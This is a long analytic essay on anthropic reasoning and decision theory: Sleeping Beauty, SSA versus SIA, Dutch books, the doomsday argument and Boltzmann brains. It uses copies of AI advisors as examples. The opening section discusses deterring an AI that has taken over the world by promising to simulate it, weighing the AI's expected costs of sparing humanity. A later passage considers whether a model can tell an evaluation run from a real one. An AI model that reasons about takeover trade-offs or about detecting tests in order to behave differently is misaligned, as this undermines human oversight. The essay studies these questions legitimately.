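### Promising to simulate a hostile AI

Anthropic capture relies on simulators who may not exist, but some people have proposed that humanity could be the simulators. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on an online mailing list that people could deter a hostile AI by promising to simulate it. Matolcsi defended a similar idea in 2024.

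Humanity could promise that if it manages to build safe AI and prosper, it will simulate many hostile AIs that have just taken over the world, and reward those that spare the people in their simulation. A hostile AI that really has taken over can't tell whether it is one of the simulated AIs, and it would give up very little by sparing humanity, since Earth is a tiny part of the space it could use.

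Let c be the cost of sparing people as a share of everything the AI could gain in the real world, q the probability it gives to being in one of these simulations, and w the reward on the same scale. The AI does better by sparing people if:

q × w > (1 − q) × c

If the loss is one trillionth, the reward one thousandth and the probability of being simulated one in a million, the expected reward is one billionth and the expected loss about one trillionth. The AI therefore expects to gain about a thousand times what it gives up, even though it is almost certain that nobody is simulating it.

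Critics doubt the probability. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued in debates on LessWrong that the reward has to come from worlds in which humanity succeeds. If people almost never succeed, those worlds have few resources to offer, so the promise works worst when the danger is greatest. Anyone a hostile AI does spare owes their life to the competence of people in the worlds that succeeded.

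A superintelligent AI might also find flaws in any simulation that people could build. Matolcsi's side can answer that the builders would have safe superintelligent help by then, and that the AI would need near certainty to ignore even a one-in-a-million chance of being in a simulation. That answer has some force, but it is less effective against the objection that other simulators may exist and want the opposite. A civilisation of hostile AIs could promise to reward AIs that wipe out their makers, and an AI that responds to such promises would have to compare the two offers.

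The plan also assumes that future people will keep a promise even though keeping it will bring them nothing by then. Whether an AI should respond to such a promise depends on its decision theory, since rewarding a copy has no effect on the original. Keeping the promise would also require humanity to simulate worlds in which an AI has just overthrown its makers, and the people in those worlds would feel real fear if they are conscious.

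Even if the plan worked, an AI that spared Earth for a reward would have a reason to leave people alive, but no particular reason to leave them free or to share anything beyond the planet. An advisor that presented the promise to a government as insurance might persuade that government to accept more risk in building powerful AI. Each added risk would make human success rarer, which would lower the probability the promise depends on.

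## How a self-locating probability becomes a decision

Once an advisor has worked out how likely it is to be near the end of history, or inside a simulation, what it decides to do depends on its decision theory. As in the case of Margaret's program, an evidential advisor takes account of what its copies will probably do, while a causal one counts only the effects of its own act. People have no copies, so they seldom notice the difference. But a ministry could run a hundred copies of an AI advisor, and copies with the same information will usually give the same advice.

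### One alarm and an unknown number of copies

Suppose a health ministry keeps its AI advisor switched off until an alarm reports an outbreak. A real outbreak starts one copy of the advisor, in the affected region. A fault in the alarm system starts 100 copies, one in each region, although nobody is ill. Real outbreaks and faults are equally common. Each copy knows all this but can't tell whether any others are running. It can order the hospitals in its region to cancel routine operations, which saves G lives if the outbreak is real and causes one death if it isn't.

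The ministry can work out the best standing instruction before any alarm goes off. If every copy cancels operations, the average result per alarm is:

½ × G − ½ × 100

That is −40 lives for G = 20 and +50 for G = 200, so the copies should act only if G is above 100.

For a copy that has just started, the probability of a real outbreak depends on the anthropic assumption it uses. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with a reference class of only the advisor's copies, the probability is 1/2, because at least one copy would be running either way. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it is 1/101, because the fault gets 100 times as much weight as the outbreak. If the alarm is false, a causal advisor expects its order to cause one death, since it controls only its own region. An evidential advisor expects 100 deaths, because its order is evidence that the other 99 copies are giving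 the same one.

| How the copy reasons | Value of acting | G = 20 | G = 200 | Acts if G is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, causal | (G − 1) / 2 | +9.5 | +99.5 | 1 |
| SSA, evidential | (G − 100) / 2 | −40 | +50 | 100 |
| SIA, causal | (G − 100) / 101 | −0.8 | +1.0 | 100 |
| SIA, evidential | (G − 10,000) / 101 | −99 | −97 | 10,000 |

The method in the first row is reckless. With G = 20, following it for a thousand alarms would save 10,000 lives in real outbreaks and lose 50,000 in false ones, even though each copy would be correct that it was risking only one life. The method in the last row is too cautious. With G = 200, it forgoes a net gain of 50,000 lives per thousand alarms because it counts the 100 copies twice, once in the probability and again in the outcome. The methods in the two middle rows agree with the ministry's plan in both cases.

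The good result for SSA with evidential theory depends on the narrow reference class. If the class also includes millions of people who exist whether or not the alarm is real, SSA gives nearly the same probability as SIA, 1/101, as it did in the coin-toss example. The evidential advisor then becomes paralysed, and the causal one gets the right answer.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that an evidential reasoner using SSA generally acts like a causal reasoner using SIA, so nobody can tell from their actions alone which probabilities they use. Ministry officials who compared the two safe advisors' orders would see no difference. But if they asked for the chance that the outbreak was real, one advisor would say 50 percent and the other 1 percent.

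### Bets that guarantee a loss

Philosophers have compared the same pairings by asking which ones lead to a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time but that together are certain to lose. The person has to know the rules in advance, since otherwise the loss might only be the result of deception. Christopher Hitchcock applied the idea to Sleeping Beauty in 2004, and R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that Beauty should bet at the odds SIA suggests. In the version below, which uses round numbers, Beauty makes one bet on Sunday and another every time she wakes.

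| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −13 | +16 |
| Each waking | +11 | −9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth +1.5 on a fair coin, so Beauty accepts it whatever her views. When she wakes, a halfer who follows causal theory values the second bet at ½ × 11 − ½ × 9 = +1. She accepts it and loses 2 overall, however the coin landed. An evidential halfer counts both tails bets, gets ½ × 11 − ½ × 18 = −3.5, and refuses. A causal thirder also refuses, because ⅓ × 11 − ⅔ × 9 is about −2.3.

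An evidential thirder avoids this trap but not the reverse one. Suppose the Sunday bet pays +17 on heads and −14 on tails, and each waking bet pays −19 on heads and +6 on tails. She expects to make the same choice at both tails wakings, so she values accepting the waking bet at ⅓ × (−19) + ⅔ × 12, or about +1.7. She accepts, and again loses a total of 2 whichever way the coin lands.

Causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from all such bets if Beauty makes the same choice at all wakings she can't tell apart, her choice gives no evidence about the coin, and a halfer keeps the same odds between heads and tails when she learns which day it is.

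The first assumption is fragile. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a variant in which evidential theorists lose whether they are halfers or thirders. It requires Beauty's choice to be evidence of what she would do if her information were different but symmetrical. AI copies would often be in that position. If a hundred copies advised different regions, each would see a different region's name but could still reasonably expect the others to decide as it did.

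*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that being open to a Dutch book doesn't make Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer. Even if that is right, and each copy of the advisor is rational, the advisor's orders in the table's first row still lose lives on average, which is what the ministry cares about.

Causal theory with SIA has a different weakness. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites a result by Piccione and Rubinstein that the best plan in advance is always compatible with this pairing if an agent's choices affect others only through exact copies. But a worse plan can be compatible with it too. Suppose a driver can't remember whether he has passed the first of two exits. He earns 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, so he should drive on.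 But if he has settled on always taking the exit, he is certain that he is at the first one. He expects that if he drove on, he would take the second exit and earn nothing, so he takes the first. In the same way, every copy of an advisor might withhold a warning because it expects the other copies to withhold theirs.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the pairing extends to cases where others predict the agent without running exact copies of it. They start from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal theory normally recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. But if the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is the predictor's simulation, its choice might determine what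 goes in the box, and taking only the closed box is worth $499,500 more on average.

Cooper and colleagues extend this to much messier predictors. If the prediction changes smoothly as the agent's probability of an act changes, they can define self-locating beliefs under which causal decision theory permits the best plan. If the prediction jumps, in some cases no reasonable beliefs have this result. A rival government might produce such a jump if it mobilised as soon as it thought the advisor more than 10 percent likely to recommend a first strike.

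### Choosing for every copy at once

Armstrong suggests doing without self-locating probabilities. In his anthropic decision theory, the agent keeps the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and asks which choice would be best if all its identical copies made it. Finnveden applied this theory to the question of settling space, and Tomasik's way of counting simulated copies is closely related to it.

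Armstrong derives this from three principles. First, an agent should be able to commit its later selves to a plan, provided they remember the plan and share the agent's preferences. Second, a problem's history shouldn't affect the decision if the agents, choices, probabilities and results are the same. Third, the problem's inner workings shouldn't affect the decision if the possible joint decisions and their value to each agent are the same. Armstrong needs the third principle only for selfish agents, and a causal decision theorist could object to it because it seems to bring in evidential decision theory.

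In his main example, Beauty can buy a coupon at every waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Let x be the price. If she cares about the total that all her wakings earn, perhaps because the money goes to a cause, buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

and she should pay anything up to 67 pence. If she cares about the average per waking, buying is worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

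and she should stop at 50 pence. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, although both believe only that the coin is fair. If the second also averages over a large outside population, her limit rises towards 67 pence. This matches the effect of a wider reference class on SSA, so the old question of whom to count returns as the question of whom to care about.

Selfish agents are harder to classify because selfishness is hard to define once an agent has copies. Armstrong finds that someone who identifies with one particular body bets like a thirder, while someone who identifies with whichever person has the right psychology bets like a halfer.

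In the alarm example, an advisor that adds up every life follows the ministry's plan. One that goes by the average result per copy within each alarm values acting at ½ × 20 − ½ × 1 = +9.5 when G is 20, so it cancels the operations. A ministry that scored its advisor this way would reward reckless decisions.

The doomsday argument changes in a similar way. Armstrong imagines someone choosing between a ticket that pays £1 if humanity has a long future and a ticket that pays £1 on an unrelated event of the same probability. Someone who wants to raise the average welfare of everybody who ever lives should prefer the unrelated ticket, because £1 raises the average more when fewer people ever live. In Mogensen's figures, a long future has a 95 percent chance and contains 1,000 times as many people as a short one, which makes the unrelated ticket worth 51 times as much. This person therefore bets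 as if the long future had a probability of 1.9 percent, the same figure that the doomsday argument gives. But the bet reflects a preference about averages, which is no evidence about pathogens or war. Armstrong concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence implies.

This is a strong reply to an advisor that wants to close the borders because of its birth rank. Few governments try to maximise the average welfare of everyone in history, and one that doesn't has no reason to act on the 1.9 percent. The theory is less helpful against the presumptuous philosopher. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds, but one who cares equally about everyone still bets on the larger universe at enormous odds, because so many copies of him would also win. Armstrong rightly says this is no stranger than any other bet on a small chance of a huge gain, though some people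 find those bets strange too.

The theory is also incomplete for copies that aren't identical. Armstrong lets such agents cooperate through a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how their decisions are related that becomes true if both hold it. When several such beliefs are possible, agents may prefer different ones, and they need an agreed way to divide the gains. He therefore presents this part as a practical proposal, not as the ideal decision theory.

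### Promises meant to prevent disasters

If being early in history is evidence that few people will follow, someone might try to exploit that evidence. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, imagines that Adam and Eve are the only people alive and will have billions of descendants if they have a child. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. They would be extraordinarily early among billions of people but typical if they were the only two, so under SSA their risk of pregnancy is less than one in a billion.

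In another case, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which would normally have a one in 10,000 chance of happening. If a child would lead to 10 billion people, SSA makes their position as the first couple five billion times as likely if the deer comes. Adam should therefore put the chance that no deer comes at only about two in a million. By the same reasoning, the couple could choose the top card of a deck that Adam has already shuffled.

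Bostrom argues that none of this gives Adam magical powers. Adam's resolution is evidence that a deer will come, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but it doesn't cause the deer to come. An outside observer who knew about the resolution would still put the chance of a deer coming at one in 10,000. We know that billions of people followed Adam, so we should expect that he would have waited in vain. Adam would be rational to expect the deer but wrong, like the ten prisoners in red cells who bet on blue.

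This defends SSA against the charge of implying psychic powers, but an advisor in Adam's position would still go hungry. Bostrom's later chapter *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, based partly on the same material, compares its function to that of a "wrecking ball" and uses such cases to argue against SSA with a reference class of all observers.

In the most troubling version, set in 2100, an all-powerful world government called UN++ learns that several gamma-ray bursts will probably damage human settlements, each with a 90 percent chance of happening. It vows that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some large factor. If the factor is 1,000, SSA divides the odds of each burst by 1,000, which lowers its probability from 90 percent to less than 1 percent. With ten possible bursts, the chance that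 none happens rises from one in ten billion to 91 percent.

An AI advisor could propose something similar for a pandemic, such as a promise to launch a trillion new AI systems if an outbreak occurs. Suppose that a disaster would cost 100 units, that keeping the promise would cost another 50, and that the disaster has the same 90 percent chance:

| How the government reasons | Expected loss without the vow | Expected loss with the vow |
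|---|---|---|
| SSA (wide class), evidential | 90 | 1.3 |
| SIA, evidential | 90 | 135 |
| Ordinary probabilities | 90 | 135 |

Bostrom notes that non-causal decision theories recommend the plan if SSA is right and a burst is bad enough. SSA and evidential theory did well in the alarm example because the reference class contained only copies making the same decision, and SSA did not change the odds between the two worlds. Here the class includes future people who take no part in the decision, and their numbers change the odds a thousandfold. Evidential theory then treats a reason to expect good news as a reason to act, even though an outsider who watched the government make the vow would still expect the burst. Under SIA, the extra weight for populous worlds cancels the effect, so the vow brings expense but no benefit.

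A government that follows causal decision theory should normally refuse to make the vow, since promises don't affect distant stars. Bostrom finds a complication for anyone who thinks that a long enough run of successful vows would amount to causation. On that view, the theory would recommend whichever choice the government expected to make. A government that expected to make the vow would have reason to think the vow would work, and so reason to make it, while one that expected to refuse would have reason to refuse.

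Anthropic decision theory leaves the probability of the burst at 90 percent. A government that wanted to raise average welfare might favor the vow, because adding people would reduce the misery per person caused by the burst, but it would still expect the burst to happen.

A causal advisor that accepts the doomsday argument runs into similar trouble with ordinary safety measures. The earlier programme of vaccines and arms control cuts the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 1 percent. An evidential advisor values it at seven percentage points, because adopting it would lower the advisor's probability of extinction from 98 to 91 percent. A causal advisor that expects the government to reject the programme is 98 percent sure of extinction. The programme would prevent four-fifths of that, so it seems to be worth 78.5 points. If the advisor expects the government to adopt the programme, nearly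 all the remaining danger comes from cases that the programme can't prevent, and it seems to be worth only 0.4 points. If the programme is expensive, the advisor will recommend it while the government looks likely to refuse, but stop recommending it once the government agrees.

### When tiny probabilities take over

Even a sound pairing of probability and decision theory can lead to fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. Many people accept the reasoning behind it in mild cases. Carlsmith mentions that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, generally prefer a 1 percent chance of saving a thousand lives, which saves ten on average, to the certainty of saving one. He also reports Ajeya Cotra's image of a "train to crazy town", on which each stop follows from the last by similar reasoning and passengers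 have to decide where to get off.

Anthropic reasoning can lead expected-value reasoning to more extreme conclusions because it deals in hypotheses with huge numbers of observers. Suppose an act would save one life, but there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that a billion copies of the advisor exist and that each copy that acts will cost a life. If the advisor chooses a plan in advance for all the copies, the strange hypothesis adds an expected loss of only 0.001 lives, so the advisor should act. Under SIA with evidential theory, the number of copies counts twice, once in the probability and once in the deaths, and the expected loss is about a million lives. But if the strange hypothesis involves a million billion copies, the plan made in advance also has an expected loss of about 1,000 lives, and even an advisor that follows it would not save the one life.

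One remedy is bounded utility, which limits how good or bad an outcome can be, so extra copies barely matter once the stakes are near the limit. Armstrong notes that with bounded utilities his theory also works in an infinite universe, where SSA and SIA break down. The drawback is that an advisor with bounded utility becomes nearly indifferent to scale at the extremes, which makes it reckless in the worst situations. Suppose the badness of losing n lives is n / (n + 10 billion), which never exceeds 1. Losing a trillion lives then scores 0.990, and losing ten trillion scores 0.999. The advisor would choose a 99 percent chance of losing ten trillion lives over the certain loss of one trillion, and so accept nearly ten times as many deaths on average.

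Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the result then depends on how finely the advisor divides up the possibilities. If 10,000 different pathogens each have a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe this year, the total risk is 0.1 percent, but an advisor that checks each pathogen separately will ignore them all. The problem is worse when many copies of the advisor are running. If 100 million conversations each carry a one-in-ten-million chance of a death, about ten people will die, even though every copy ignored the risk in its own conversation.

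The threshold also works poorly with SIA. A hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a trillion and a billion times as many observers rises to about 0.1 percent under SIA, which is a thousand times above the threshold. An advisor that applies the threshold after SIA therefore keeps the kind of hypothesis the threshold was meant to exclude, and excludes the smaller universe in the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, which SIA has reduced to one in a trillion.

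## Why the theory is unsettled and hard to test

An AI advisor that tried to set its probabilities by following expert opinion would find little agreement. In a large 2020 survey of professional philosophers, roughly 430 answered a question on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Of these, 28 percent accepted or leaned towards one-third, 19 percent favoured one-half, and 53 percent chose neither. Questions of this kind typically went to about 1,100 people, so most of those asked probably skipped it or didn't know the subject well enough to answer. Decision theory is no more settled, since 31 percent in the same survey would take one box in Newcomb's problem and 39 percent would take both. When asked which groups have conscious members, 39 percent included future AI systems and 27 percent ruled them out, which matters to anyone who counts only conscious beings as observers.

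### What each position costs

| Position | Chance of heads when Beauty wakes | Doomsday argument | Most serious cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling assumption (SSA) | 1/2, if only her own awakenings count | Works | Answers change with the reference class |
| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | 1/3 | Cancelled | Near-certainty about the universe before any test |
| Full non-indexical conditioning | 1/3 | Cancelled | No verdict if the universe is large enough |
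| Full indexical conditioning | 1/2 or 1/3, depending on the class | Works | Still needs a reference class |
| No compelling self-locating probabilities | 1/2 | Not compelling | No reason to expect a blue cell in the dungeon |

SSA also implies that a vow like UN++'s could make gamma-ray bursts unlikely, and SIA commits people to the presumptuous philosopher's odds. Neal proposed full non-indexical conditioning to avoid both results. Under this method, you don't treat yourself as a random pick and consider only how likely it is that someone with your exact memories exists.

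His argument against SSA adds a prince to the Sleeping Beauty story. The prince sleeps in the same room and wakes on both days however the coin lands, with his memory erased in between. If he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, since she is awake on only one of his two days after heads and on both after tails. Beauty now has the same information as the prince. If she still says 1/2, they give heads different probabilities even though they agree on all the facts and on the coin's fairness. They can agree under SSA if the reference class contains the awakenings of both, but then the answer is 2/5, which nobody had proposed. If the class contains the awakenings of all humans, both arrive at about 1/3.

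Neal gives another case, which involves no memory loss. A sailor has a partner in each of two ports and tosses a coin. On heads he has one child, with the partner whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. On tails he has one child with each partner. A child of his who knows all this, but not which city the book lists first, should think it 1/3 likely that he is the sailor's only child, because his mother was certain to have a child after tails and had only an even chance after heads. This is a strong argument for one-third. A halfer has to explain why Beauty's awakenings differ from the sailor's children in a way that matters, and it is hard to see how they do.

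Under Neal's rule, your memories don't favour any theory if the universe is big enough, because someone with exactly those memories almost certainly exists in it, whatever the laws of physics. Neal restricts his main results to universes that are unlikely to contain such duplicates. In smaller universes, his rule favours theories that predict more observers, as SIA does.

Brewer and colleagues try to remove that preference. Their full indexical conditioning, in a preprint of October 2026, multiplies Neal's term by a term like the one in SSA. If there are M observers and each has a tiny chance ε of having your exact memories, then

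(M × ε) × (1/M) = ε

provided M is at least 1. The number of observers cancels, so your existence shows only that the universe isn't so hostile that nobody was likely to arise.

The doomsday argument survives this treatment. A birth rank on its own rules out only totals smaller than that rank, but the SSA term still divides the weight of every possible total by its size. In Mogensen's example, the odds of a long future therefore fall a thousandfold, and the risk of early extinction rises from 5 to 98 percent. Brewer and colleagues call the factor modest because good information about the future would outweigh it. They also accept the reverse inference, that someone who somehow knew she was the last human alive should lower her estimate of how many people had lived before her. They likewise accept that someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about populations should be 75 percent sure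 that Monaco has more people than the United States. They regard such cases as ordinary bad luck with data, which can happen with any statistical method.

Their claim that the choice of reference class makes no substantive difference is harder to accept. Suppose one theory implies a thousand observers and another implies a billion, and 10^20 rocks exist either way. With only observers in the class, their formula leaves the theories at even odds. With the rocks included, it favours the second theory by about a million to one, which is the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion again. Brewer and colleagues could reply that a rock has no memories to reason from, but then someone has to decide which things do, which was the original problem. They themselves say that too small a class gives wrong results, because a class containing only yourself turns their rule back into Neal's.

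Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that the search for the right rule is a mistake. She distinguishes superficial from pure self-locating uncertainty. A man who wakes without an alarm and doesn't know what time it is has the superficial kind. His body woke him at one particular time, an outsider could estimate that time in the same way he does, and ordinary evidence can settle what he should think. A man who learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, and wonders whether he is the original, has the pure kind. Every physical fact about the two men is already fixed, no process placed him in one body instead of the other, and an outsider has nothing left to estimate. Adlam thinks that any probabilities that add up to one are then rationally permissible.

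Adlam's view removes much of the support for confident claims about multiverses and simulations. But it implies that if a prison has ninety blue cells and ten red ones, a prisoner who is 99 percent sure that his cell is red is making no mistake. She answers that betting on blue at 90 percent follows from wanting as many prisoners as possible to win, and that the odds express that goal.

The distinction is useful for AI systems. If a model's run contains a text that no other run contains, an outsider can also ask whether the run with that text is a test, and the share of runs that are tests is relevant to the answer. If evaluators copied a real conversation exactly, so that the real run and the test were identical from the inside, the uncertainty would be purely self-locating, and on Adlam's view rationality would not require any particular probability.

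### Two opposite answers in 2026

Researchers are still trying to settle the Sleeping Beauty problem. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends the answer one-half and argues that thirders mistake the weight of an event for its probability. If a game pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a player who gets 50 heads in a hundred tosses wins 150. A third of the winnings come from heads, although the coin landed heads half the time. Zhang also compares thirders to the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert, who thought that the chance of at least one head in two tosses was 2/3. D'Alembert counted heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and two tails as three equally likely cases, but the first is as likely as the other two together.

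Elga's argument for one-third depends on the researchers being able to toss the coin on Monday night. Zhang replies that in this version, when Beauty hears that it is Monday, she also learns that nobody has tossed the coin yet. He therefore allows her to give heads a probability of 1/2 at that point, instead of the 2/3 she would give in the original version. But if she gives heads 1/2 then, and considers the two tails awakenings equally likely, her probability for heads before hearing the day must be 1/3. Zhang's reply therefore seems to imply that Beauty should answer 1/2 if the toss is on Sunday and 1/3 if it is on Monday night, though he agrees that the two versions have the same probability distribution.

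*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defended one-third seven months later. It imagines an outsider, Prince Probability, who may or may not meet Beauty. Before he enters any laboratory, he gives heads a probability of 1/2, already knowing that she will wake at least once. When he meets her awake, he changes it to 1/3. Neal made a similar argument with a prince twenty years earlier, and halfers who were not persuaded by it have little reason to accept this one. Russell (2023), in *Sleeping Beauty's evidence*, summarises his answer to what Beauty should believe as "That depends."

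### Why trials and track records don't decide

An obvious suggestion is to run the experiment many times and see which answer does better. One can score forecasts by squared error, so that someone who gives heads a probability p is penalised (1 − p)² when it lands heads and p² when it lands tails. These are the total penalties over 1,000 tosses, half of them heads:

| Scoring method | Always answers 1/3 | Always answers 1/2 |
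|---|---|---|
| A penalty at every awakening | 333 | 375 |
| One penalty per toss | 278 | 250 |

The thirder scores better if every awakening counts, and the halfer scores better if every toss counts. The dispute is about which to count, so scoring the answers can't settle it. The physicist Berry Groisman made a similar point with coloured balls. An experimenter tosses a coin many times, putting one green ball in a box after each heads and two red balls after each tails. The chance of putting in a green ball on a given toss is 1/2, but the chance of later drawing one from the box is about 1/3. Zhang thinks Beauty's question resembles putting in a ball, while Groisman thinks it resembles drawing one out.

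Laboratory experiments can't test the harder cases. In one of Neal's examples, researchers recruit you for an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely at first. A larger experiment was more likely to recruit you, so being recruited raises the probability of 20 subjects from 5 percent to 9.5 percent and lowers the probability of one subject from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. This reasoning resembles SIA, but anyone would accept it because you existed beforehand and might not have been chosen. Theories about the size of the universe imply different numbers of people in the first place, and an experiment can't reproduce that difference because everyone it could recruit already exists.

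Forecasts of extinction are also hard to test because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. If humanity survives, the forecast appears to have failed, but someone who holds SSA can still defend the rule behind it. The quick form of the doomsday argument gives a 95 percent chance that the total number of people who ever live will be at most 20 times the number so far. If everyone in history made this forecast, 95 percent of them would be right however long history lasted, just as the promised share of the AI systems that forecast an end within one doubling would be right. Long survival therefore doesn't refute the rule, since it only means that today's forecasters were among the 5 percent who were wrong.

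Changing the reference class is another way to avoid the Doomsday argument's conclusion. Neal imagines that our descendants implant computers in their brains before they settle the galaxy. If those people don't belong to our reference class, the class ends early, as the argument predicts, even though the galaxy is full of people. He also suggests counting intellectual communities instead of individuals. The past contained many separate communities, which modern communications have merged into one. A civilisation that settled the galaxy would probably remain one community, while a collapse would break it into many again. Under SSA, our position in a single worldwide community would then favour settling the galaxy over collapse. Neal also points out that, under the argument, discovering that another 100 billion people had lived in ancient China could double our odds of reaching the stars. He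 thinks the argument must be wrong because none of these considerations depends on facts about rockets or asteroids.

Bets can at least show that a policy loses money. But as Armstrong found, different probabilities can lead to the same bets when combined with different ways of counting consequences. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) provides a new example. Its Beauty doesn't maximise her expected winnings. She follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers that maximises the growth rate of wealth, and the paper concludes that her bets are then consistent and no Dutch book works against her. Suppose that at each waking she can stake a fraction f of her wealth on tails at even odds. Planning on Sunday, with a fair coin and two bets after tails, she maximises

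½ × ln(1 − f) + ½ × 2 × ln(1 + f)

which is largest at f = 1/3. A thirder who thinks only about the present waking maximises ⅓ × ln(1 − f) + ⅔ × ln(1 + f) and also stakes a third. So does a halfer who counts both of the tails bets. Someone watching the three of them bet would learn that they all had a good policy, and nothing about what any of them believed.

### Weinberg's prediction

One anthropic argument in cosmology made a successful prediction. The cosmological constant describes the energy of empty space, and simple estimates from quantum theory make it around 120 orders of magnitude too large. In 1987, Steven Weinberg pointed out that if the constant were more than several hundred times the present density of matter, space would have expanded too fast for galaxies to form. If the constant varies between regions of a much larger universe, observers can exist only where it is small.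 Weinberg expected observers to find a value within the permitted range, and probably not a tiny fraction of its upper limit, because nothing favours values very close to zero. In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which implies a constant a little over twice the present density of matter.

This impressive success doesn't help to choose between SSA and SIA. The upper limit needs only the principle of Bostrom's fishing net, which nobody disputes. The expectation that the value wouldn't be far below the limit also needs the assumption that we are typical of the observers in the larger universe. SSA and SIA agree about that, because they disagree only when theories differ in the number of observers, and here a single theory fixes the total number across all its regions. The evidence is also weaker than it seems, because physicists have to guess how the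 constant varies and which regions contain observers. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) points out that different assumptions about how typical we are, and about which facts to take as given, can lead to the same prediction, so a correct prediction doesn't confirm any particular set of assumptions.

SIA predicts a crowded universe, and the silent sky seems to count against it, but supporters can explain the silence. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) treats the missing civilisations as tacit support for a destructive "infection" that keeps the number of observers down, and uses Weinberg's argument as a precedent for estimating a quantity nobody has detected. Grace had earlier used the same silence to argue that the Great Filter is ahead of us. When SIA conflicts with the evidence, its supporters can always add another reason why observers are missing,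 so the prediction tests the added reason more than it tests SIA.

### Whether we are typical

Hartle and Srednicki (2007) dispute the assumption of typicality in *Are We Typical?* They imagine a theory on which intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter. Because Jupiter is so much larger than Earth, these "jovians" would greatly outnumber humans. Hartle and Srednicki argue that it would be absurd to reject the theory without looking at Jupiter, merely because it makes humans untypical. They call this error the selection fallacy, which is to calculate as though some process had picked us at random from all intelligent beings. They also point out that if noticing that one is human were a random draw, the two of them would count as two draws, and the factor by which the evidence counted against jovians would be squared.

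They propose instead to ask of each theory only how probable it makes our data, where the data say that observers like us exist somewhere. To illustrate this, they imagine a universe that passes through many cycles, each of which is red or blue. On one theory all the cycles are red, and on the other only some are. Suppose that 1 percent are red on the second theory, that each cycle has a one in 1,000 chance of containing observers, and that we see red. If the theories started at even odds, these are the results:

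| Number of cycles | Probability that all are red (Hartle and Srednicki's method) | The same under SSA or SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | 61.3% | 99.0% |
| 1 million | 50.0% | 99.0% |

In a large universe, both theories make it certain that somebody sees red, so seeing red is not evidence for either. Neal's rule has the same defect. Hartle and Srednicki accept this result, but *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) rejects their method because of it, arguing that the method "would put an end to experimental science". In a large enough universe, every possible reading appears on some instrument, so under their method no reading could count against any theory. Building a second laboratory would even be unwise, because extra observers would make each result less conclusive. The paper therefore defends typicality on the grounds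 that scientists have relied on it in every experiment and have done well.

Don Page, a physicist whose work Hartle and Srednicki had criticised, replied in *Typicality Defended* (2007) that the probabilities a theory assigns to all possible observations should add up to one. This requirement favours theories on which we are typical, without any extra assumption. Page agrees that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us untypical. Hartle and Srednicki allow people to favour typicality through their starting probabilities, as long as they say so. The two sides still differ on where the assumption enters, and an experiment is unlikely to settle that. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) tried to use data to judge the assumption. With the theory held fixed, assuming typicality made our observations more likely, but when the theory could vary too, some combinations of a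 theory and an assumption other than typicality did better.

*Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) takes a sensible middle position by separating justified from unjustified uses of typicality assumptions. Scientists have to assume that repeated measurements are typical of what they measure, because inquiry can't start otherwise, though that assumption could turn out to be false. This supports trusting a thermometer, but it gives much less support to the claim that one's birth rank is typical of everyone who will ever live, because science doesn't require that claim.

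### Boltzmann brains

The dispute about typicality extends to Boltzmann brains. If the universe lasts long enough, random fluctuations will occasionally assemble a working brain, complete with false memories. These brains are extremely rare, but in a universe that lasts forever they would eventually outnumber all the brains that evolved. If we are typical observers, we should then be Boltzmann brains, whose experiences are nearly all chaotic. Page took the orderliness of our experience as evidence that the universe is limited in time and space, and in one paper he considered whether it is likely to decay within 20 billion years, which is a doomsday argument applied to the whole universe.

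Hartle and Srednicki answer that brains with different experiences are irrelevant, because we can test a theory only against our own data. Their reply doesn't solve the problem of the rare Boltzmann brains whose experiences match ours exactly. There would be infinitely many of those too, and we couldn't tell from our present experience that we aren't one of them.

The physicist Sean Carroll offers a different reply, based on what he calls cognitive instability. If our best physics implied that nearly everyone with our experiences was a Boltzmann brain, we would have to conclude that our memories of telescopes and experiments were probably random, and we would lose our reasons for believing the physics. Nobody can hold the theory and also have good grounds for it, so Carroll thinks we should give it very little credence, even though no observation has refuted it.

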